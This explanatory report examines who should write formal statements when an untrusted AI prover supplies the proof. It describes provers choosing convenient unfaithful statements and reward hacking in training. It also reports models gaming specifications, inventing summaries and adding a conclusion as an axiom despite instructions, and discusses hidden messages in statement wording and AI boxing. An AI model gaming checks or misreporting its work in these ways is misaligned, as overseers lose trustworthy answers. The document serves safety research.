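# Who should write the formal question when an untrusted AI supplies the proof

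## From a question to a checked theorem

A formal proof is a mathematical proof written in a language precise enough for a computer to check every step. For decades people slowly wrote such proofs by hand. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which AI wrote in 11 days.

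Nobody has to read the 13 million lines, because a program checks them. Someone with no reason to trust an AI system can therefore still trust a theorem that it proved, which is why formal proof interests people who worry about AI as well as people who like mathematics. But the check covers only a formal statement, meaning a claim in the same precise language as the proof. People ask their questions in English, so somebody has to translate them. If the translation is wrong, the proof is still valid, but it proves something else. Who should do the translating when nobody trusts the AI that supplies the proof?

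### Four roles

Getting from a question to a checked answer involves four roles. The asker poses a question in ordinary language. The formalizer turns it into a formal statement. The prover searches for a proof of that statement. The checker, a small program, goes through the proof step by step and accepts or rejects it. One party can hold more than one of these roles, which causes the problems discussed below.

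Suppose the asker wants to know whether Fermat's Last Theorem is true. It says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. The formalizer writes this claim in Lean, a widely used proof assistant, which is software for writing and checking formal proofs. The prover, here an AI system, produces a proof. Because the prover is untrusted, nobody believes its output until it has been checked. Lean's checker, which users call the kernel, then checks the proof and accepts or rejects it.

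In older software, the formalizer was hardly a separate role because the user wrote the formal statement. *The internals of Lean* (van Doorn, 2024) describes two kinds of program. With a proof assistant, the user also writes the proof, and the program checks both. With an automated theorem prover, the program either finds a proof or fails. An AI system that writes Lean can read a whole paper and produce a formal version of it, including the statement, which Hales and others call autoformalization. Someone then has to decide who the formalizer is.

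For the Riemann hypothesis, a 19th-century conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, the formal statement and the proof came from different sources. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof he had found with the help of AI, written as 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof. The statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's human-reviewed library of definitions and theorems, where experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted it. Volunteers put that statement in a separate file and confirmed with two comparison tools that Alpöge's library proved exactly this statement, so nobody had to wonder whether the AI had chosen a more convenient one. They also ran the proof through several independent checkers.

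### Statement and proof

A theorem in Lean has two parts, the claim and its proof. Lean accepts a claim without a proof if the placeholder `sorry` is written where the proof should go. *The Math Is Haunted*, a post on the programming blog overreacted, begins this way, with a theorem that 2 = 2 followed by `sorry`.

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who writes the blog Xena, shows how a statement can go wrong on its own. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) he gives this version of Fermat's Last Theorem:

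`∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n+b^n ≠ c^n`

In words, the statement is that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ differs from cⁿ. It looks right, and it compiles, which means that it is a well-formed claim in Lean. But it is false, because Lean's natural numbers start at 0, and with a = b = c = 0 and n = 3 both sides equal 0. Fermat's claim was about positive numbers. Adding the condition that a, b and c are greater than zero makes the statement faithful, which means that it expresses what the asker meant.

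This mistake is fairly benign, since no proof of a false statement will compile and somebody would soon look for the reason. But if the asker had told the prover to either prove or disprove the statement, the prover could prove the negation in a line or two with a counterexample that uses zeros. The checker would correctly accept that proof, and the asker would wrongly conclude that Fermat's Last Theorem is false. A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is even worse, because no failure prompts anyone to look for it.

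The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a page of guidelines for people who announce proofs, lists cruder confusions. Writing the claim that 2 + 2 = 5 in Lean and giving it a name does not prove it. A user can also name a complicated formula `TheRiemannHypothesis`, but a proof of that formula establishes only what the formula means, whatever its name. Lean's syntax is flexible enough that a user can even redefine the natural numbers, or the operations on them, and write a line that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but states something else.

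A formal statement can differ from the question it is meant to express even when nobody cheats. In October 2026 the AI company OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, some of them with Lean code. Of the 290 theorems that came with code, Buzzard counts around 38 where the code does not state the main theorem of the paper. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4 rather than the conjecture. Buzzard notes that OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who knew only that the paper "came with Lean" could easily have believed that a computer had checked the proof of the conjecture.

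Reading the statement is sometimes a big job, because each term rests on a definition, which rests on further definitions. A recent attempt just to state the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, needed over 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. When the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, its statement depended on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library that AI had written. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the classification. He thinks the strongest evidence by far that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. The proof is decent evidence against honest mistakes, many of which would have made the theorem false and so unprovable. It is much weaker evidence if whoever wrote the definitions was free to adjust them until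 a proof went through.

### What the checker guarantees

Pollack (1997), in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, separated two questions long before AI wrote any of these proofs, and he also used Fermat's Last Theorem as his example. Given a supposed machine-checked proof of the theorem, a reader has to find out whether it is really a derivation in the formal system and whether what it derives is Fermat's Last Theorem. To address doubts about the derivation, Pollack proposed having independent programs check it.

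Lean does this part well. The kernel accepts a proof only if the statement follows from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imports. Another command lists the axioms a theorem depends on, so a user can spot an extra assumption or a `sorry` left deep in the supporting material. Checkers do have bugs, however. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) describes a July fix for a bug that let a malicious program get a proof of any theorem past the kernel.

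The kernel cannot check whether a formal statement means what was intended. *Validating a Lean Proof*, a chapter of the official Lean Language Reference, says that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, "but not whether it is the intended statement". A university lecture, *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, identifies the language model's step as the one weak link in the chain of trust.

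The manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as malicious code, whatever the AI's intent, and it includes "unaligned AI" among the high-risk cases that call for its strictest procedure. That procedure begins with someone writing the statement in a trusted environment, before any proof arrives. Even then, the manual lists human error in the statement as a remaining risk.

### Why a checked answer could be safe to hear

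A mathematician who misreads a statement loses some time and may be embarrassed. The stakes are higher when people want to use answers from an AI that might be hostile.

An old proposal in AI safety is to build an oracle, which Sarma and Hay (2017) define in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* as an AI system that only answers questions, so that it affects the world only through the person who reads the answers. An oracle far cleverer than its users could choose answers that manipulate them, for instance into granting it more power. One countermeasure Sarma and Hay list is to restrict its answers to "yes" and "no".

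Most of Christiano's (2010) post, *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, is about the box, an encryption scheme that lets a computer run a program without the program having any detectable effect outside. The post also describes a filter on the program's output, which is the part relevant to formal proof. If a problem has a unique answer that a program can verify, the user can arrange to see the AI's output only when it passes verification. The AI gains some influence when a problem has several acceptable answers, since it can choose which of them the user sees.

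Christiano noticed in a follow-up, *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010), that proofs themselves have this weakness. He imagined a brilliant and hostile genie in a bottle whose owner asks it for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A theorem has many valid proofs, and the genie could pick one that contains an encoded threat. So the filter should withhold the proof and report a single bit, whether a valid proof arrived. It should also report at a fixed time, say after exactly ten minutes, so that the genie cannot send signals through its timing.

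Christiano then described a way to recover an entire proof from many such bits, each from a different genie. He later withdrew that scheme, after critics argued that the genies might coordinate their refusals without ever communicating. He thought the earlier post on boxing had held up surprisingly well. The argument about a single checked answer is simpler, and it does not need the AI to cooperate. It has four premises:

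1. Somebody other than the AI fixed the formal statement before the AI started work.
2. The statement has one acceptable answer. For a yes-or-no question logic takes care of this, because a consistent system never proves both a statement and its negation.
3. The checker accepts only valid proofs.
4. Nothing leaves the box except the checked answer, at a time set in advance.

Given all of these, the answer is settled before anyone switches the AI on. A benevolent AI and a malicious one will give the same answer if they answer at all. The AI can only choose whether to give that answer or stay silent. By withholding a proof it could have found, it may still nudge its users toward other questions, but silence is a very narrow channel compared with free text.

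Most of the discussion under Christiano's follow-up concerns the genies' incentives and whether anyone can write a checker without bugs. Hardly anyone asks who wrote the statement, perhaps because the running example is the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had pinned down long before. But the argument fails without that premise, even if the box and the checker are flawless. Go back to Fermat, and suppose that the AI receives the question in English and writes its own Lean statement. If it writes the version for positive numbers, it can return a proof that the statement is true. If it writes the version that lets in zero, it can return a proof that the statement is false. Both proofs are valid, and each statement has exactly one right answer. Yet it is the AI that has decided whether the asker hears "yes" or "no". (Whether an AI would have any reason to prefer the wrong version is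 a separate matter.)

The premise is also hardest to meet for the questions that matter most. Christiano's example was to have the boxed AI design a second AI and prove it friendly to human beings. A commenter on the boxing post doubts that anybody has a formal language expressive enough to describe friendliness, and calls even stating it formally "incredibly difficult". Mathlib has no entry for a concept like that, so it becomes tempting to give the translation to the most capable system available.

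### The statement as common input

Computer scientists have had a theory of untrusted provers since the 1980s. In *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* (1985), Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced proofs conducted as a conversation. The procedure takes a statement as input. The recipient then questions the prover and ends up convinced that the statement is correct, with a very small chance of error.

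Goldreich (2008), in *Probabilistic Proof Systems*, gives the standard definition. There is a prover with unlimited computing power and a verifier with little, which plays the part of the checker. Both receive the same assertion, x, which Goldreich calls the common input. An interactive proof system for a set S of true assertions must then meet two conditions:

- Completeness: if x is in S, the verifier always accepts after talking to the prescribed prover.
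- Soundness: if x is not in S, the verifier rejects with probability at least 1/2, whatever strategy the prover follows.

Repeating the conversation k times cuts the chance of fooling the verifier to 2⁻ᵏ, so 20 rounds bring it below one in a million.

Soundness holds against every possible prover, which is what an untrusted AI requires, but it holds for a given x. In the formal definition, a prover's strategy is a function that takes x and the messages so far and returns the next message, so the prover does not choose x. If the prover also supplies x, soundness still holds formally, because the verifier will almost never accept a false assertion, but the verifier may accept a true one that nobody asked about. Goldreich stresses that a proof system never relies on the prover to protect the verifier's interests, but letting the prover write the question means relying on it to protect one of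 them.

Newer work on AI keeps the same arrangement. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, observe that the classical results need a computation in well-defined mathematical form, while many tasks for AI depend on human judgment, such as reviewing a long legal contract where a person would have to judge every passage. Their protocols treat human judgment as a black box that the computation can query, and the verifier queries it far less often than the computation does. This works, for example, when the result is robust, meaning that changing a small fraction of the human answers would not change it. The range of questions is considerably wider as a result, but the prover and verifier still both start with the input and a description of the computation, and the protocol does not produce that description.

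A person, a trusted model or the prover itself can write the formal statement. People wrote the one for the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib. A trusted model is an AI system that its users have grounds to believe will not deliberately mistranslate the question, usually because it is weaker than the prover and well tested. This report calls it self-formalization when the prover writes the statement that it goes on to prove.

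## Why a prover that chooses the statement may choose a convenient one

Suppose a company asks an AI system to prove that its program never shows one customer's record to another. The system writes a formal statement and proves it, and the checker accepts the proof. None of these steps ensures that the statement matches what the company meant. The system may have proved a convenient formalization, an unfaithful statement that looks like the company's question but is easier to prove than the faithful one.

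### Five ways to make the question easier

For software, the formal statement is usually known as a specification. In loose notation, a faithful one for the company's question might be:

`∀ r a b x, a ≠ b → belongs r x b → ¬ shown r x a`

No run of the program shows one customer's record to another customer.

The prover could weaken the conclusion. With `shownInFull` in place of `shown`, a program passes even if it leaks every record with only the postcode missing. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The program Max returns the largest number in a list, but its specification requires only that the result be no smaller than any number in the list. Returning 100 for the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 would satisfy it. Sometimes changing the word order is enough to weaken a statement. The extreme value theorem says that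 a continuous function on a suitable set has a highest point, meaning an x where the function is at least as high as at every y. *The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) swaps two phrases and gets the claim that for every y there is an x where the function is at least as high as at y. That is trivially true, because x can be y itself.

An added assumption can have the same effect. A statement that assumes only one customer is logged in at a time leaves out every run in which two sessions overlap, and a program might well mix up two customers in just those runs. The specification of Max also has this fault, because it assumes a non-empty list although the program handles empty lists too.

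Assumptions can also contradict each other. If a statement assumes that a and b both log in during a run, and also that only one customer ever logs in, no run meets both assumptions. The statement is then vacuous, so it holds for every program, including one that prints all the records on its home page. *ProofPatch* (Che, Xu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a theorem about a number that is below 3 and above 5. Contradictions in real cases are harder to see. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a formal version of an entry in a reference work on mathematical functions, in which two assumptions about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals could not both hold. A check that translated the statement back into English had judged it faithful, and someone found the contradiction only when reviewing the proof. The paper adds an automatic test that replaces the conclusion with a meaningless placeholder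 and tries the proof again. If the proof still compiles, it never depended on the conclusion, most likely because the assumptions are contradictory.

A changed definition is even harder to notice, because the line that people read can stay the same. Suppose the prover defines `belongs r x b` to mean that b is the only customer the program shows x to during run r. The statement is then true by definition. A record that leaks to two customers belongs to neither, so it never counts as a leak.

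The last way is to take the easier reading of an ambiguous word. The program might send b's whole record to a's browser and hide it on the page, where a could find it in the page's source. If "show" means "display on the screen", the program did not show the record. A lawyer could defend that reading, so it is hard to call the translation a mistake, but the company would surely have wanted to hear about the leak.

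All of these changes help a prover report that the program is safe. To report a leak instead, a prover could, for instance, count the company's own support staff as customers, so that an ordinary support call becomes a counterexample.

### Selecting statements by whether they can be proved

Even if a prover usually translates correctly, most of the statements it proves can be unfaithful, because unfaithful statements tend to be easier to prove. Suppose it drafts 1,000 candidate statements, of which 700 are faithful. It proves 10% of the faithful ones, which is 70, and 60% of the 300 unfaithful ones, which is 180. Of the 250 statements with proofs, 28% are faithful, compared with 70% of the original drafts.

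In general, let f be the share of candidates that are faithful, p the chance of proving a faithful one and q the chance of proving an unfaithful one. The share of proved statements that are faithful is then

fp / (fp + (1 − f)q).

A proof multiplies the odds that a statement is faithful by p/q. Here the odds fall from 7 to 3 in favor to 18 to 7 against. A proof raises the odds only if p is larger than q.

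Suppose the program really does leak records. The faithful statement is then false, so no prover can prove it, and any certificate must be for some other statement. On the same numbers, each try has a 30% chance of producing an unfaithful draft and a 60% chance of proving that draft, so it succeeds 18% of the time. With ten independent tries, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.82¹⁰, or about 86%, and the company then receives a valid proof of the wrong statement. Real tries are not fully independent, because a model that translates the question the same way each time gets fewer than ten real chances, but the prover also has no reason to stop after ten tries.

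The same problem arises in ordinary programming. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied what happens when a model keeps writing programs until one passes a set of tests. If a wrong program can pass, extra attempts don't make the passing program more trustworthy. When they penalized wrong programs that passed, the best number of attempts was often below ten. They treat proof checkers as the exception, because a checker never accepts an invalid proof. This is correct when the statement is fixed, but if the prover also writes the statement, a checked proof is an imperfect test of whether the prover answered the question, much like an incomplete set of tests for a program.

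In *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning*, Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026) translated a model's answers to competition problems into Lean and looked for proofs to help choose among the answers. When they read 45 of the proved statements, only about 43% were faithful translations. The rest were true but irrelevant, or trivial identities saying that something equals itself. The sample was small, one person judged it, and the translating model was weak, with 7 billion parameters. The answer selected using Lean was correct 96% of the time when most of the model's sampled answers had proofs, but only 20% of the time when few did.

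*Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) detects some unfaithful statements without anyone having to read them. If a problem has one right answer and Lean accepts proofs of two different answers, the formal statement must be wrong. Two provers together proved at least one answer for 46% of the statements and two different answers for 5.4%, so at least about a tenth of the statements with proofs were suspect. The method misses every unfaithful statement for which only one answer is proved. Among accepted statements, the unfaithful share was largest for the hardest contest, the AIME. The formula predicts this because p is lower for hard problems, but hard problems may also be harder to translate.

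### Accident, filtering, training and intent

No one in these studies needed to be dishonest. A convenient statement can come about in four ways, and they call for different remedies.

A formalizer can write a convenient statement by accident. Forgetting that Lean's natural numbers include zero, or misreading a sentence, can produce a statement that happens to be easy to prove. A better formalizer makes fewer such mistakes.

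Filtering can occur whenever a procedure discards whatever fails, even if no mistake favors the prover. *LeanSide*, a system that helps students with proofs by translating their written steps into Lean, is an example. Experts judged that it had unfaithfully translated 18 of 1,038 correct steps (about 2%) but 22 of 117 incorrect steps (about 19%). According to *LeanSide* (2026), the most likely cause was a loop that revised each statement until it compiled. Some of the students' errors kept the Lean version from compiling, so the loop fixed them, although the model had been instructed to preserve the student's meaning even when it was wrong. As a result, some incorrect steps had no faithful translation that could compile, and an unfaithful one was accepted instead.

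Training can have the same effect. If the reward depends on finished proofs but not on whether the statement is faithful, the model can learn to write statements that are easy to prove. It may then write one on its first try, without anyone filtering its attempts.

Finally, the prover may identify the faithful statement and choose another, perhaps to finish a proof or to make the asker believe a particular answer. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) quotes a model that wrote that one reading "would make the theorem trivial" and then used that reading. Even written reasoning like this does not establish why the model chose it. The paper therefore defines formalization gaming by its result, as an unfaithful translation that let a proof succeed where a faithful one would not have, regardless of intent.

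A checked proof looks the same whether the model mistranslated the question by accident or chose a statement that was convenient to prove. Asking the same model to translate the question again will catch some accidents, but a model that prefers the convenient statement can write it again.

### What training rewards

A careless reward can teach a model to write convenient statements. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of attempt more common. In *FormaRL*, Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) trained a model to translate problems into Lean and rewarded a statement only if it compiled and a second language model judged that it matched the problem. When they removed the second condition, the model soon learned to write the same simple, irrelevant statement for every problem. Given an exercise in complex analysis,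 it produced a theorem called `realPartConstantImpliesConstant` whose entire content was `False`. All of its statements compiled, but none matched the problem. A reward for proofs would have ruled out `False`, which has no proof, but not `True`, which is trivial to prove.

SpecRL comes closer to self-formalization, because the model writes a specification together with the hints that Dafny needs to verify it. The model starts from a finished program and earns a reward between 0 and 1: 0.05 if the output contains usable code, another 0.15 if it compiles, 0.30 more if the program verifies, and up to 0.50 for a specification that rules out wrong outputs. A specification that guarantees nothing (`ensures true`) can still verify, which would earn 0.50, while a serious attempt that compiles but fails to verify would earn only 0.20. The model could learn to write trivial specifications and be slow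 to unlearn this. To prevent that, Huang and colleagues give no reward for trivial specifications such as `ensures true` and `requires false`, which assumes something impossible.

That penalty was a precaution. The paper explains what a model may learn without it, but does not report a training run in which that happened. A ban on a few trivial phrases also cannot catch the weak specification of Max, which does not look trivial. To catch such cases, the last part of the reward tests each specification against outputs that the program cannot produce. In the paper's worked example, the weak version of Max rejects one of four wrong outputs and a better version rejects three. When the researchers removed this part of the reward for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, its score for ruling out wrong outputs dropped by 14%. However, the tests compare the specification with what the program does,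 not with what anyone wanted it to do. If the company's program leaks records, a specification that allows the leak can score very well.

For the master's thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a model to write Dafny programs that meet a given specification. The average reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581, but Tan inspected five of the tasks and found that some of the gain came from programs that met the specification without the model solving the problem. In a task about packing cowbells, the specification required only that the result be at least zero, and the program `result := 0` satisfied it. In another task, the specification included a helper function that computed the answer, and the model just called it.

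Tan then asked another model, Claude Opus 4.5, to rate 2,334 tasks for difficulty, for how faithful their specifications were, and for whether they gave away the solution. He kept 1,149 and did a new training run on them, in which the held-back reward peaked at 0.247 and ended at 0.097. How much of the earlier gain came from weak specifications is hard to say, because five tasks are a small sample and the filter also removed the easiest tasks. Training on the better tasks did help a larger model that could read the verifier's error messages and try again. It solved 5.4% of the held-back tasks before training and 31.1% after.

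All the specifications that Tan's model exploited came with the tasks, and in the later runs the training setup penalized changes to them. The study therefore shows that a model can learn in training to exploit weaknesses in the specifications it is given. It does not show whether a model that writes its own specifications will learn to put weaknesses in them. Such a model would have an easier job, though, since it could create a loophole instead of having to find one.

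LongCat-Flash-Prover, a system trained to write proofs in Lean, falls between these cases and shows that a prover can benefit from controlling only part of the statement. The scoring program checked that the definition of the target theorem stayed the same, but it let the model edit the rest of the formal context. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) reports severe reward hacking as a result, with the model collecting rewards for proofs that only appeared to prove the theorem. The developers fixed the reward and resumed training from the 80th step, after which the cheating largely stopped.

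Models also game tasks that have nothing to do with proofs. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) introduces eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something its users would not want. In one, a model has to summarize several articles, but one file is empty and the scoring program checks little more than the format. Some models invent a summary for the empty file. Every frontier model in the study gamed a majority of the settings at least some of the time. Grok 4 did so most often, and two Claude models least often. The rate of gaming rose by 32% to 170% in all four pairs of models that were compared before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning.

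Most of those models date from 2025, and none of the eight settings involves a formal proof, so the rates are weak evidence about a prover in late 2026. The effect of training is more relevant, because the training in all four pairs used math and coding problems whose answers a program can check, and provers are trained with the same kind of reward. The increase was also much larger in the coding settings, about 300% on average, compared with 43% in the other settings.

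### When a finished proof is evidence of a faithful statement

Buzzard argued on Xena that the best evidence for the huge statement of the classification of finite simple groups is that it was proved. This argument works if errors are random, since a random error will often make a statement false. *Ax-Prover* (2025) reports a case in which an automatic translation turned a problem about prime numbers into a false statement, and the prover found the inconsistency and proved the negation.

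Suppose 70% of statements are faithful and the prover can prove half of those. Random errors make most of the others false, so it can prove only 5% of them. By the formula, a proof then raises the chance of faithfulness from 70% to 96%. Now suppose the prover instead picks errors that let a proof go through, and can prove 95% of its unfaithful statements. A proof then lowers the chance of faithfulness from 70% to 55%. The proof is equally valid in both cases, but in the second the prover would have discarded any error that made the statement false.

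Two sets of experiments suggest that innocent errors make a statement false less often than the argument requires. Mohammad and Sheikh altered theorem statements by fixed rules, such as dropping a condition or swapping quantifiers (the "for every" and "there is" of a statement). An automatic prover failed on 3% of the faithful statements and 41% of the altered ones, so it still proved most of the altered ones. With those rates in the formula, a successful proof would raise a 70% starting chance that a statement is faithful to only 79%.

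The prover failed on 62% of the altered statements that dropped a condition, but on only 18% of those that confused one type of mathematical object with another. Dropping a condition makes a claim stronger and so more likely to be false.

Che and colleagues got a less encouraging result when they ran automatic tests for counterexamples, contradictory assumptions and unnecessary assumptions on a large set of statements that people had labeled as faithful or not. The tests exposed only 5 to 8% of the unfaithful statements. The rest were true and consistent but didn't express the intended claim.

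A finished proof is stronger evidence that the question was formalized correctly when the statement has many interlocking definitions, because a mistake then has more chances to make the theorem unprovable. For a short statement about a program, a proof is modest evidence even when everyone is honest.

### Stronger provers

Accidentally unfaithful statements probably become less common as AI improves. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* found fewer unfaithful statements from stronger formalizers. In a separate screening of statements by GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model from OpenAI, the same detection method flagged only 1.8% of problems.

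The pressure from filtering and reward also weakens on questions where the prover can prove the faithful statement. In the example that gave 28%, if a stronger prover could prove 90% of the faithful statements and 95% of the unfaithful ones, 69% of the proved statements would be faithful, almost the same as the original 70%. The prover would then gain little from an easier statement except saved effort. If the stronger prover also translated faithfully 95% of the time, about 95% of its proved statements would be faithful.

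But for some questions, the prover cannot prove the faithful statement, because it is false or too hard. Any proof it finds is then a proof of the wrong statement, and a stronger prover finds such proofs more easily. Suppose the prover translates faithfully 95% of the time and can prove 95% of its unfaithful statements. Each try has only about a 5% chance of producing a wrong certificate, but the chance of at least one is 39% after ten tries and 99% after a hundred. Better translation therefore makes the prover much safer if it gets one try, but hardly safer if it can keep trying.

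Some of these questions can be moved out of the dangerous group. If the company's program leaks, a capable prover could prove that it does by exhibiting a run in which the leak occurs. Rewarding either answer equally removes the reason to force a "no". The prover should also be able to say that it has found neither proof. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that a chance to bail out of an impossible task substantially reduced gaming but did not eliminate it. People with a stronger prover will bring it harder questions, so there may always be many that it cannot settle.

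None of this is reassuring if the prover cares which answer the asker believes. Such a prover may have a reason to avoid a faithful statement that it can prove, because the proof would give the answer it doesn't want to give. A more capable prover can find a distortion that is harder for a person to notice.

### Messages in the wording

Even a prover that writes only faithful statements can send information through its choice of which one to write. For example, Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated with the condition n ≥ 3 or n > 2, and with the exponent first or last in the list of variables. These four versions are all faithful and equivalent, so a prover that can submit any of them can send two bits of information (log₂ 4 = 2).

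Two bits pose little threat, but each further yes-or-no choice adds another bit, and 30 choices allow more than a billion versions. A statement that needs thousands of lines of new definitions has far more room for a message, and its names and comments can contain ordinary text. The message might be for the person who reads the statement or for another AI system that processes it later.

Christiano's filter was meant to close this kind of channel by reporting only whether a valid proof arrived. That report is enough when somebody else wrote the statement. But when the AI formalizes the question itself, learning that "the AI proved something" does not answer the company's question. Someone has to read the statement to check whether it is faithful, and by reading it they receive whatever the prover put there.

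A program could narrow the channel by rewriting every statement in a standard form before anyone sees it. The tool built by Che and colleagues, for example, ignores variable names when it compares two statements. But deciding whether two mathematical statements are equivalent can be as hard as proving a theorem, so no program can reduce all equivalent statements to a single form, and some of the prover's choices will always reach the reader.

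## When the prover formalizes its own question

The simplest way to use an AI prover is to give it a question in English and have it write both the formal statement and the proof. Harmonic offers this with its prover Aristotle, according to the product's web page, *The AI agent that proves software correct*.

A prover that formalizes its own question typically looks for the question's concepts in Mathlib and writes its own definitions for whatever is missing. It then writes the theorem with `sorry` in place of the proof and tries to fill the gap. When Lean rejects an attempt with an error message, the prover can change the proof, but it can also change the statement or a definition, and Lean will accept either kind of repair. Once everything compiles without `sorry`, the prover returns the file, often with an English summary, which may be the only part the asker can read.

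An unfaithful statement may result from incapacity, where the prover tries to translate the question and gets it wrong. Some of these mistakes make the statement easier to prove, and others make it harder to prove or false. The cause may instead be incompleteness, where the prover translates part of the question correctly and leaves out the rest. It may also be selection for provability, where an unfaithful statement survives because the prover found a proof of it. The calculation in the previous section shows how large that effect can be. If selection is the cause, unfaithful statements should cluster on questions whose faithful version the prover could not prove, and they should tend to appear after failed attempts.

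### A direct test for gaming

Kim and colleagues looked for that trace. They gave 303 short logic problems in English to GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, two reasoning models from 2025. The problems came from two collections, 203 from FOLIO and 100 from Multi-LogiEval. For each problem, the model must decide whether a conclusion is true, false or uncertain given some premises. It writes the premises as Lean axioms and the conclusion as a theorem, then tries to prove the theorem or its negation. Mathlib has no definitions for Hannah or her student job, so the model has to invent all the vocabulary.

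In the self-formalization part of the experiment, the model wrote axioms, theorem and proof in one pass and could revise them when Lean reported errors. A baseline prompt let it choose its answer. A "directed" prompt told it to prove a particular answer or report failure, and the researchers tried both true and false for each problem. A "nudged" prompt added a hint that a literal translation might not be enough, and left out the worked example in which a model reports failure. The researchers ran every condition three times.

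The researchers found no evidence of systematic gaming, which they defined to exclude mistranslations that block a proof. With the baseline prompt, the models answered "uncertain" in 27 to 43% of cases, and their definite answers were right 94 to 98% of the time. Under the other two prompts, the models reported failure in 40 to 76% of cases instead of forcing a proof. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, examined 124 wrong answers that came with a valid proof and judged the translation faithful in 95. A faithful translation with a valid proof should not give a wrong answer, so many of these problems were probably ambiguous or had a wrong answer key. The researchers found eight faulty problems in FOLIO, seven of which had contradictory premises. With those removed, at most four FOLIO problems per model and prompt had proofs of both answers.

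The wrong answers show a faint sign of selection. Under the nudged prompt, 17 of 49 rested on unfaithful translations, compared with 12 of 75 under the other two prompts. The share was highest, 11 of 27, for nudged problems whose correct answer was "uncertain", where no faithful translation can yield a proof either way. The numbers are small and do not overturn the null result.

The null result also depends on how well the detection methods work. When the researchers checked 50 of the judge's verdicts by hand, they found six errors that it had missed. In one problem, the judge failed to notice that DeepSeek-R1 had turned a design by Max into a design that Max adores. Most of the automatic signals also depend on a wrong or contradictory answer. In another problem, the premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the question is whether it won the most at the last summer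 Olympics. A proof needs a rule connecting the place to the event, which the premises do not include. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as if it were already about the Olympics, so the premise and conclusion became the same formula. Its answer, "true", matched the answer key, and nothing flagged the error.

The researchers also split the work into two stages. The model first wrote the axioms and the theorem. In a second call, the same model received that file, the English problem, and an instruction to supply a proof without changing the axioms or the theorem. GPT-5 added axioms anyway in 107 of 909 runs. The researchers excluded two of these because the problems were faulty. In 59 of the remaining 105, GPT-5 had added the conclusion as an axiom, and in 12 the new axioms contradicted the others, so anything could be proved. On problems where GPT-5 added axioms in some runs but not in others,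 the runs with added axioms took 2.06 attempts on average and the rest took 1.31, as selection for provability predicts.

Wrong definite answers also became more common. FOLIO has 69 problems whose answer is "uncertain", which makes 207 runs. GPT-5 gave a definite answer with a valid proof in 13 of those runs when it worked in one pass and in 90 when it worked in two stages. But an added axiom did not always lead to a wrong answer. On the medals problem, GPT-5 added the conclusion as an axiom, completed the proof, and still answered "uncertain".

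These results do not show that separating formalizer and prover makes things worse, because the same model did both jobs and the second stage could not send a bad translation back. The second stage's prompt also showed only a successful proof as an example, whereas the baseline prompt included an honest "uncertain" answer. A simple comparison of the two files exposes the axioms GPT-5 added. DeepSeek-R1 added an axiom only once, and its errors were mostly in the translation, which had no earlier file to compare against.

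### Specifications for real software

A bug report leaves much more room for omissions than a logic problem of a few sentences. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) gave 500 real issues from open-source Python projects to the model Claude Opus 4.8. They also built a correct formal specification for each issue. They repeated the experiment with three verification tools: Nagini, which works on Python; Velvet, which is built on Lean; and Lean itself.

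Without any help, the agent resolved 85.0% of the issues, as measured by hidden tests. When it had to write a specification and verify its code against it before submitting, it resolved 85.6%, 85.0% or 83.8%, depending on the tool. Writing its own specification therefore didn't help. When the researchers supplied the correct specification, the agent resolved 95.1% on average.

Some of that gain came from the specification revealing which functions need fixing. That information alone raised the rate to 88.2%, and the rest of the specification added another 6.9 points. The pipeline that wrote these specifications could also see the correct fix, which a person describing an unsolved problem cannot. The 95.1% is therefore closer to an upper bound than to a forecast of what an outside formalizer would achieve.

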